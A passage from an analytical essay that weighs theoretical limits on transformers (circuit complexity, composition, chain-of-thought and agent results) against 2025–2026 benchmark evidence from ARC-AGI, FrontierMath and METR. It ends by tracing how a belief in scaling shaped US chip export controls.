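*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) gives the best-known limit on accuracy by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit here is a network of gates that each output 0 or 1. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and the depth (the longest path from input to output) stays the same as the input gets longer.

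Parity is in TC⁰. For a list of four steps, four gates can check whether there were at least one, two, three and four swaps. If there were three, the gates output 1, 1, 1, 0. Flipping the second and fourth outputs gives 1, 0, 1, 1. A final gate checks whether at least three of these values are 1, which happens exactly when the number of swaps is odd. A longer list needs more gates but no more depth. The TC⁰ limit therefore doesn't rule out parity, so Hahn's results are of a different kind.

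Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a TC⁰ circuit can simulate one pass through any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided that the transformer's numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. This is a reasonable assumption, because the base-two logarithm is only about 20 for an input of a million tokens, and real models use 16 or 32 bits. More precise arithmetic doesn't seem to avoid the limit, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) analyses levels of precision that it describes as far beyond what is practical.

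Tracking five cups is much harder than tracking two. A theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that it is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as the helpers' rounds do. Fixed-depth circuits can track three or four cups, even though the order of the swaps matters there too, but nobody has found one that can track five. Most complexity theorists believe that none exists, because such a circuit would make TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class, but nobody has proved that the two classes differ. So the claim that a single pass can't solve the five-cup problem for every n is a well-supported conjecture, not a theorem.

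Merrill and Sabharwal limit their result to exact solutions for sufficiently large inputs, and it does not cover a model that reads back its own output. The inputs may have to be very large before the limit applies. A transformer could use the helpers' method for as long as it had layers left. If each round took two layers, a 60-layer model could follow 2³⁰ swaps, or about a billion, which is far more than its context could hold. Fichtl and colleagues likewise note that such tasks are manageable for short contexts if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the length.

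### Looking up one answer to find another

Width can also be a limit. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studied function composition, which means using the result of one lookup as the input to another. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people and the professions of n women, then asks for the profession of John's mother. The model has to find that John's mother is Helen and then find Helen's profession.

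Within a single layer, the position that holds "John" draws on both lists at once, before it can know that Helen is the woman who matters. All it gets from the list of professions is a weighted sum and a total weight from each head. With H heads, vectors of d numbers and p bits per number, that comes to H(d + 1)p bits. A summary that could answer a question about any of the women would have to encode the whole list, which takes n log₂ n bits. Peng and colleagues therefore proved that one layer can't solve the problem reliably if

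H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

If the shortfall is R bits, the layer answers at least a fraction R/(3n log₂ n) of all possible questions wrong. The original transformer had eight heads with 64 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, H(d + 1)p is 8,320 bits. A list of 1,000 names needs about 9,966 bits, so R is 1,646 and the error rate is at least 5.5%. With 10,000 names, it is at least 31%. The limit does not affect a layer with 96 heads of 128 numbers, as in OpenAI's GPT-3, until the list has about 14,000 names.

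A swap is also a function, from old places to new ones, so the cup problem is a long chain of compositions. But describing a function on five places takes only about 12 bits, so this theorem doesn't restrict even a small layer. The difficulty in the cup problem comes from the number of swaps, rather than from the number of names as in the mother problem.

Real models have many layers, and a second layer could look up Helen once the first had found her. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to multiple layers by treating each one as a round of messages between positions. It proves that a model that isn't wide enough can't solve a longer chain of compositions, matched to its number of layers. Peng and colleagues also reported that chatbots of the time made mistakes with far fewer names than their theorem requires. Their theorem therefore doesn't explain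 those mistakes, which most likely came from what the models had learned.

### Writing the order after each swap

The cup problem becomes easy if the model can write down the order after every swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. There are 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, so 1,200 rules cover every case, and a fixed number of layers can apply them. The total depth of the computation grows with n, because each pass starts from text that earlier passes produced.

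Several theorems describe how much a chain of thought adds to what transformers can compute. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys most of them. The table shows what some transformer can compute on an input of n tokens with a chain of thought of a given length.

| Length of the chain of thought | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ at most |
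| Proportional to log n | Slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that needs only a fixed number of memory states, including the five cups |
| Proportional to a fixed power of n | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

A related theorem by Li and colleagues shows that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit with T gates if it writes out T steps. Peng and colleagues warn that a single layer needs far more written tokens for a long chain of compositions over many names than for one composition.

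These results mean that fixed depth restricts a model that has to answer at once, and today's leading models usually don't have to. Working through the steps in writing takes more computation, however. Writing out five letters after each of 1,000 swaps takes 5,000 passes instead of one, and each pass can start only after the previous one finishes. If difficult work depends on long chains of thought, a country needs many chips to use an advanced model widely, as well as to train it.

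### A single transformer and an agent with memory

The positive results usually depend on letting the transformer's precision grow with the input, or on using a different transformer for each maximum input length. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) examines what one fixed transformer with a chain of thought can do on inputs of every length. Its standard is Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that an idealised computer with unlimited memory could.

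A transformer with fixed precision provably can't perform some tasks on inputs of every length. On a long enough input, the numbers that encode position begin to repeat, and some attention weights become so small that they round to zero. For example, it can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length, because it eventually can't distinguish a very long sum from an even longer one.

They then allowed unlimited precision but required the model to prefer each correct token by some fixed margin. In a transformer with L layers, changing one of n tokens can move the output by at most a constant times

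(ln n)^(L−1) / n

This is close to Hahn's limit, with an extra logarithm for each layer after the first. The fraction eventually approaches zero, so the model can't keep its margin on any task where a small change to a long input changes the answer. The cup problem is such a task, even for a model that writes out every order, because the model must still find the next swap in the list, and its attention to any one entry becomes too weak as the list grows. Under certain conditions, including a limit on how many different chains of thought the model may use, the chance that training produces a transformer that is correct at every length is zero even if the margin isn't required.

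How long an input "eventually" requires depends heavily on the number of layers. For two layers and a million tokens, the fraction is about 0.000014. For 60 layers, it stays above 1 until the input has roughly 10¹⁵⁰ tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The constant in front of the fraction would shift that number, but for a deep network the formula alone gives no useful limit at any length people will ever use. Under these theorems, a model that answered correctly up to a trillion tokens and gave one wrong answer beyond that would also count as a failure.

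An agent with external memory avoids the problem. In the design that Qiao and colleagues analyse, one transformer selects the next step and another carries it out, while simple tools fetch the relevant part of the memory and write the result back. The cycle repeats until the first transformer ends it. A single model with two prompts can do both jobs. For the cups, the memory would hold the current order and the remaining swaps, and the transformer would process only one order and one swap at a time, so its task would be no harder after a million swaps than after ten. Qiao and colleagues proved that such agents are Turing complete even if their transformers have fixed precision.

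They also compared the two approaches on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with one to 30 operations. The single model could reason in writing but had to finish in one response. The agent chose one operation at a time, worked it out and replaced it with the result. With GLM4.5-air, the single model got 72.9% right and the agent 83.4%. At 30 operations the agent led by 35 percentage points, and with two smaller models it led by 18 and 23 points. On short expressions the agent sometimes did worse, because each extra step gave it another chance to make a mistake.

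The experiment illustrates the benefit of splitting up a task, but it doesn't test the theorem, because 30 operations is far below the lengths at which a single transformer must fail. The theoretical difference also matters less than it seems, since laptops and brains have finite memory and so aren't Turing complete in the strict sense. The agent counts in favor of the sufficiency claim, because the transformer makes every decision and works out every result, while the tools only move text around.

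### Whether other architectures escape

A limit on transformers is a reason to look for another architecture only if that architecture doesn't share the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that most alternatives do share it. They trace the TC⁰ limit to the transformer's parallel processing and suggest that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. They call this idea speculative.

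The evidence mostly supports them. Fichtl and colleagues explain that state-space models are in TC⁰ too, and that alternatives to attention that use less compute tend to have the transformer's limits as well as their own. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) adapts the composition theorem to a single state-space layer. A traditional recurrent network can track the cups because it updates its state after every swap, but it has to read the list one token at a time during training.

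One exception is Gated DeltaNet, the linear layer in Qwen's hybrids. It corrects the value its memory holds for a key by some fraction of the error, which is the new value minus the stored one. Suppose the memory represents two cups by holding 1 in the first position and 2 in the second. Let the key be (1, −1)/√2 and the new value zero. The lookup gives −1/√2, so the error is 1/√2. Writing back the whole error adds (0.5, −0.5), which leaves 1.5 in both positions, so the cups can no longer be told apart. Writing back twice the error adds (1, −1), which leaves 2 and 1, so the cups have swapped positions.

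The standard layer writes back at most the whole error. A version that could write back up to twice the error could track five cups through any number of swaps in one pass, if its arithmetic were exact. Developers could therefore remove this weakness by adjusting one component of a hybrid, which further supports the view that the transformer will change gradually.

### Computing a rule and learning it

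All these theorems concern whether suitable weights exist, and don't show that training would find them. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (March 2026), Gray, who works at the company Kortical, tested on a small scale whether training can find such weights. Gray wanted to know whether transformers can only interpolate, that is, predict new cases from their similarity to training examples.

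The task used a row of 101 cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every time step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells made up of itself and its two neighbours hold 1, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns. Gray hid one of them by never scoring the model's predictions where that pattern occurred. The table shows why guessing from similar patterns gives the wrong answer if the hidden pattern is 111.

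| Pattern | Next value | Cells that differ from 111 |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 (hidden) | 0 |
| 110, 101, 011 | 0 | 1 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 1 | 2 |
| 000 | 0 | 3 |

The three most similar patterns all suggest 0, and so does a vote of all seven. Gray proved that several standard methods based on similarity must get the hidden value wrong, and in the experiment they scored 0%.

The transformer had two layers and predicted four time steps in a row. A wrong value for the hidden pattern at one step led to wrong predictions for other patterns at the next, which were scored. In the main version, the model passed its probabilities from one step to the next without rounding them, so that training could trace a later error back to its source. The table gives the results for this rule and for a five-cell rule, for which Gray hid eight of 32 patterns.

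| Rule and training | Successful runs | Average accuracy on hidden patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Three cells, 50 passes through the data | 8 of 80 | 10.6% |
| Three cells, 220 passes, only patterns that had failed at first | 47 of 60 | 71.5% |
| Five cells | 10 of 10 | 96.7% |
| Five cells, values rounded between steps | 1 of 10 | 65.5% |
| Five cells, one time step only | 0 of 10 | 63.1% |

Always giving the most common answer on the five-cell rule would score 62.5%, so the model learned almost nothing about the hidden patterns from single steps. The proof that interpolation fails covers only the three-cell rule.

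In a second test, a small transformer had to identify which two operations had been applied to a set of integers and write out the calculation. Gray left one of the 49 possible pairs of operations out of training. For the four pairs he examined most closely, the transformer's average accuracy on the missing pair ranged from 28% to 73%, compared with at most 18% for the simpler methods. Without the intermediate steps of the calculation, the transformer's accuracy fell to between 6% and 33%.

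Gray concludes that the architecture isn't restricted to interpolation, and this seems right. His other claims are modest. He says that small models on artificial tasks don't show what large language models do, that some runs fail, and that his result proves something is possible but doesn't predict that scaling will continue to work. The paper's title claims more than the experiment shows. The model never saw the hidden value, but the data determined it, and a conventional equation solver could recover it every time from two steps. The transformer therefore made a deduction from indirect evidence, which is much less than inventing a new idea.

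The failures are just as informative. A network can compute the three-cell rule exactly. If s is the number of cells that hold 1, the answer is

s − 2 × max(0, s − 1) + 2 × max(0, s − 2)

and max(0, …) is the operation that a transformer's feed-forward network already uses. Yet only one run in ten found a solution in the first round of training. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that feed-forward networks can't carry out exact symbolic operations, partly because chatbots explained how to compare decimals and then said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. The formula is a counterexample to the general claim. The chatbots' mistake shows that they hadn't learned to apply the method reliably, and Zhang studied models without tools or reasoning aids.

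Yuan and colleagues' survey also blurs this distinction by including the addition of long numbers among the tasks that a single pass can't do. The TC⁰ limit doesn't support that, because circuits weaker than TC⁰ can add. The survey's better evidence is that transformers often fail on sums longer than those they were trained on, which is a problem of learning.

### Tasks of human size

AGI, under any of the usual definitions, has to do what people do, and people work on finite problems with the help of paper, computers and colleagues. Few people could follow 1,000 swaps in their heads without a mistake, but almost anyone could with a pencil and enough patience. A transformer that writes down intermediate results and stores them in files can work in much the same way, so the theorems give no reason to think that it can't reach AGI. They do refute the idea that a single pass could solve every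 problem with enough training, but few supporters of the transformer rely on that idea.

Fixed depth could still matter when a transformer has no time to write out its reasoning. A robot that has knocked over a glass can't produce a thousand tokens of reasoning before it moves its hand. People also rely on fast reactions in such cases, usually practised ones, so a shallow computation may be enough. The theorems don't show whether training can produce the right computation.

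The mathematical limits also don't address the critics' most serious complaints, that models need too many examples and stop learning when training ends. A theorem that threatened the sufficiency claim would have to show that no transformer could learn some ordinary human skill from a realistic amount of experience, even with tools and memory. Nobody has proved anything close to this, and it would be very hard to do because the proof would have to cover every training method, including those not yet invented.

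## What the results of 2025 and 2026 show

The theorems don't establish what a model will learn in training, so the results of trained systems are better evidence. The table shows how scores on four tests changed over about eighteen months, and the objection each test is relevant to. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the standard harness.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
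| ARC-AGI-2, grid puzzles | 3.0% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) | Language models can't work out new rules (Chollet) |
| ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | They learn inefficiently and lack world models (Chollet, LeCun) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 98% (Astra, September 2026) | Networks need explicit rules to reason exactly (Marcus) |
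| METR's time horizon, mostly software tasks | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025) | About a working week (Astra, reported November 2026) | Errors compound over long tasks (LeCun) |

### Puzzles and games with unknown rules

In 2024 Chollet said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that LLMs were a dead end for AGI and that OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years, as Afifi-Sabet recounts in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. At first, results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of his grid puzzles, supported his view, as o3 solved almost none of them. By early 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, listed 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 a puzzle and 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro at $15.72. In July both Sol and Claude Opus 5 passed 90%. These models may lack other abilities, but they can find an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

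Yet in the same month Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, found this contrast both scandalously bad and scandalously good. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games on grids of 64 by 64 cells. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent on these games, reports that 25 are public and that ARC Prize keeps 55 for official scores and 55 for competitions.

The score depends on how few actions a player takes. If a human player needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, then

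level score = (h / a)²

with a limit of 115%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each one.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that people have solved every game, not that a typical player scores 100%. At launch, the formula's human baseline was the second-best of ten beginners, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains; the paper now uses the "upper-median" player. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but Alberto's statement that people reliably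 score over 90% is hard to reconcile with the formula.

### What the software lets the model remember

Sol scored 7.8% partly because of the test software. The official software discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI had the software keep the reasoning and summarise old moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

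Astra showed the same effect when ARC Prize tested it with both kinds of harness at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with good memory and no reasoning effort than with poor memory and maximum effort. Good memory was also cheaper, with the best run on OpenAI's settings costing about $342 a game, compared with $475 for the best standard run. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game. The Next Web also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%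 in about two months.

A model's score on a game shows very little about its general ability if it had software written for that game. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with software made for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in his reply to OpenAI, ruled out harnesses containing knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that the developer reports them along with the cost. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, where the model must choose what to write down. That seems a little strict. People remember their train of thought from one move to the next without writing it down, so OpenAI's settings are probably closer to the conditions of the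 human testers.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher criticism from independent researchers, who attribute Astra's records to heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. The standard run is evidence against much of this criticism, because every company's model gets the same simple interface and Astra still doubled the previous best score.

### Fewer actions than people, but more practice

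ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, it had expected that even a model that solved a game would need far more exploration than a person. With OpenAI's context management and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

This is the most direct evidence against Chollet's objection, because he defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. But the score counts only actions taken inside the game, so it doesn't account for the advantage of a model that has practised on thousands of similar games in training.

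Opus 5, which raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July, shows some sign of such practice. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic hasn't explained the gain and that it developed the model after the games' format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it can't have learned them from the game. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older model. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

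ARC Prize says beating the test doesn't prove AGI, because the games are small, have fixed goals and always respond to an action the same way. The games also don't test continual learning, which Sutton and Tworek think current models can't do. A model can carry notes through a game, but it doesn't have to become a better player over months while keeping its other skills.

### Rules that the model writes for itself

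Astra's notes from the games are relevant to what Marcus and LeCun believe is missing. Astra invented a compact algebraic shorthand for the objects, their positions and the order of its planned moves. In a separate test where it had a programming tool, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program that found paths, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and then used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

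These rules amount to a world model that ignores irrelevant detail, as LeCun says a world model should. But a grid of coloured cells that behaves the same way every time is very different from a cup on a cluttered table. The results therefore have little bearing on LeCun's main argument, which concerns physical knowledge that nobody writes down. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still considered LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

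Marcus also held his position. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that he disputed the claim that Astra is AGI. The notes partly support him, since the model did better when it could write explicit rules and run them. Symbolic methods have other recent support. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. Combined with the neural network that had won the 2025 competition, the program scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, while ARC Prize lists that network alone at 24.0%.

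Still, Astra wrote a system of rules for these games on its own, and nobody had built one into it. Marcus could reasonably call the result neurosymbolic, but if a transformer can write the symbolic part whenever a task requires it, developers don't need a new architecture to supply it.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult math problems with definite answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4. The rise from about 5% is real, but the two scores are not exactly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43.

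The models have since gone beyond problems with known answers. In late November, *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, reported that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mathematicians must still confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. If the proof holds, it is strong evidence against the view that these systems can only recombine known solutions, though it doesn't show what Claude could have done without Alpöge.

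These results count against the strong form of Marcus's objection, that neural networks can't follow exact rules through a long argument. They are weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because mathematical answers can be checked reliably, which is what reinforcement learning needs most. Progress has also been uneven between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Differences in training are a likelier cause of this split than differences in architecture, but neither company has published enough to confirm this.

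### Long tasks and compounding errors

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks AI models can finish. It times people with suitable skills on each task, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the model works, so a model with a one-hour horizon might need only five minutes for a task that takes a person an hour.

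METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 60 minutes, GPT-5 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Relaying a report by The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) states that models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

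LeCun's formula assumes that a model has the same chance of a fatal error in every hour's worth of a task, so its success rate on a task four times as long is the original rate to the fourth power. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours on METR's tasks. The formula therefore predicts a success rate of 0.8⁴, or 41%, at 16 hours, while METR's estimate was at least 50%. The gap is small and the estimate uncertain, but the fall in the error rate is large. GPT-4's 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes, so a horizon of 16 hours means that the rate of fatal errors per hour of human work fell by a factor of about 270 in three years. LeCun can still argue that errors eventually make the model fail, but this now happens on tasks that take a person days rather than minutes.

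METR attaches several warnings to its estimates. It called values above 16 hours unreliable because too few of the tasks it had in the spring of 2026 were that long. A correction in March lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%. METR's original report, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), said that models couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how the rapid gains corresponded to effects in the real world. Many readers skip these warnings, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people posting the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work.

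### Work without an answer key

A program can check the results of most of METR's tasks. For the November update, METR added longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised, and said researchers need to do much more work on tasks like these.

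Two other tests used real work and had similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases are very few, and both models are older than Astra. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong tried six newer models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

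OpenAI has published the most detailed figures from inside a laboratory. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October, the share of research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are large gains, but a model with a true horizon of a working week would complete far more than half of such tasks.

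The gap is wider for work that has to be right most of the time. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's tasks give lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times skilled people with no special knowledge of the project, and an insider might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave a difference of three or four times.

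Task length alone doesn't explain these failures. If agents failed only because errors accumulate at a steady rate, agents that complete 46% of three-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take about 52 minutes. Naam's figure for 80% success is 16 minutes, so agents must be failing many short tasks for some other reason. OpenAI's breakdown suggests that the type of work matters. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that runs its models.

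Routine computer work also remains unreliable. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary programs, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, up from 65.7% at 75 minutes for Sol. Astra therefore finished at most 72.6% of the tasks, and fewer if the score includes credit for partial work. Partial work can still be a failure for the user, as when a tax form that needs to be submitted is only nine-tenths complete.

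Agents can be very useful despite all this, because people choose the problems and reject the bad results. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi summarises a METR investigation into progress at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because the published report leaves out much of the evidence at Anthropic's request. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration.

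### The small network that beat the language models at Sudoku

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues, introduced HRM, a network with only 27 million parameters and no pre-training on text. HRM solved more than half of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles on which Wang and colleagues reported 0% for leading language models of the time. The result seemed to show that the language models failed because of their architecture.

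HRM works on the whole grid at once. A fast module generates possible steps towards a solution, and a slower module updates an overall plan. After several rounds the network has a complete answer, which an outer loop feeds back for another attempt, so the network can revise any square at any time. A language model that writes out its answer digit by digit can't change a digit after writing it, though it can try alternatives first in its chain of thought. The result fits LeCun's complaint about committing to one token at a time.

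The Sudoku result is much weaker evidence against the sufficiency claim. HRM had trained on Sudoku, while the language models were general systems working without tools. A short conventional program can solve these puzzles by trying digits and backing up when they fail, and language models can write that program.

HRM also did well on ARC-AGI-1, the original grid puzzles, where Wang and colleagues reported 41%. When ARC Prize checked the claim in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, as *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis* summarises. ARC Prize then removed or replaced one part of the system at a time, and found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well as the two-module design. The outer loop made a large difference, especially during training, and so did training on altered copies of the puzzles. Most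 of the performance came from memorising solutions to the specific puzzles in the test.

Later work supports the same conclusion. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) raised HRM's score on Sudoku-Extreme from 54.5% to 96.9% by changing how the network was used, and also concludes that HRM's two modules aren't what makes it work. A simpler successor with one small network won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, calls repeated refinement with feedback the year's main theme, and found it both in tiny networks with 7 million parameters and in software around commercial models.

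The two modules in HRM were made of transformer layers, and its apparent advantage over the transformer came mostly from letting a transformer revise its answer.

### What the transformer can take credit for

ARC Prize could reach that conclusion because Wang and colleagues had released their code. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can run the same experiment on Astra or Claude. Between models, a laboratory may change the training text, the practice environments, the amount of compute, the layers and the harness, and then publish a single score. Outsiders can sometimes isolate the effect of the harness by running the same weights in two ways, as ARC Prize did, but they can't isolate the effect of the architecture.

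The architecture may well have changed. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers that had early access to Astra, calls it a "lightly looped supermodel". In a looped transformer, each token passes through some of the same layers more than once, which gives the model more steps of computation without more parameters. This description is only a hint and does not come from OpenAI, but one unusual result fits it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on 37 sets of tasks without letting it write out any reasoning, and estimated that its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted only that the horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028. Astra's gains were clear on tasks with several dependent steps, such as using one lookup to find the next, which should be hardest for a model of limited depth.

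A loop would produce that pattern, but so would more ordinary layers, or training that taught the model to do more in each pass. The estimate is also rough, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets, leaving few hard tasks to measure it with.

Much of this uncertainty doesn't matter for the sufficiency claim. A supporter can accept that reinforcement learning caused most of the gains if the core is still a transformer and makes the important decisions. OpenAI's context settings contain no knowledge of the games, so Astra was clearly making the decisions there. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether Astra's core is still a transformer, although a model that merely reuses its attention and feed-forward layers would count as one under most definitions.

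The results don't show that the transformer is better than the alternatives. Nobody has trained a very different network with as much compute and reinforcement learning, so another design might have done as well or better. The gains may come from scale and training rather than the architecture, as Amodei's hypothesis would suggest.

The failures are just as hard to attribute. Laboratories can easily reward a correct proof, but they have no comparable way to reward a good choice of research question, whose value may take years to become clear. The models' poor judgement could therefore come from the lack of a training signal or from a limit on what a transformer can learn. Researchers could find out by training a transformer and a model of another design on the same large set of expert-graded research proposals, with the same compute, and then testing both in a field left out of the training.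 If only the transformer failed, its architecture would be the likely cause.

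## How a belief in scaling shaped US export controls

The officials who designed the US chip controls relied on a theory about compute and had none of these results. They worked out the policy in 2021 and 2022, and the first rule took effect on 7 October 2022, 54 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### What officials believed before the first rule

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology and China in the Biden White House, described the theory behind the controls in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*. He and his colleagues expected the scaling laws to hold, meaning that models would keep improving as developers used more compute. They concluded that AI that seemed only passable in 2022 might soon be extremely good, and that advanced chips gathered in large data centres would matter a great deal in building it. McGuire expected such systems to plan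 military logistics, make better battlefield decisions than commanders, pilot weapons and give their owner the advantage in hacking.

McGuire recalls that some officials were completely convinced, while he thought it was a strong possibility but "not at all a guarantee".

Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, was one of the more confident believers in scaling. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he credits the 2020 scaling laws paper by Amodei's group with giving mathematical support to what had been an intuition. When GPT-3 came out that May, he became convinced that large investments in compute would bring returns. That summer he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington should worry less about data and more about computing power. He says he couldn't prove any of this when he arrived at the White House in 2021.

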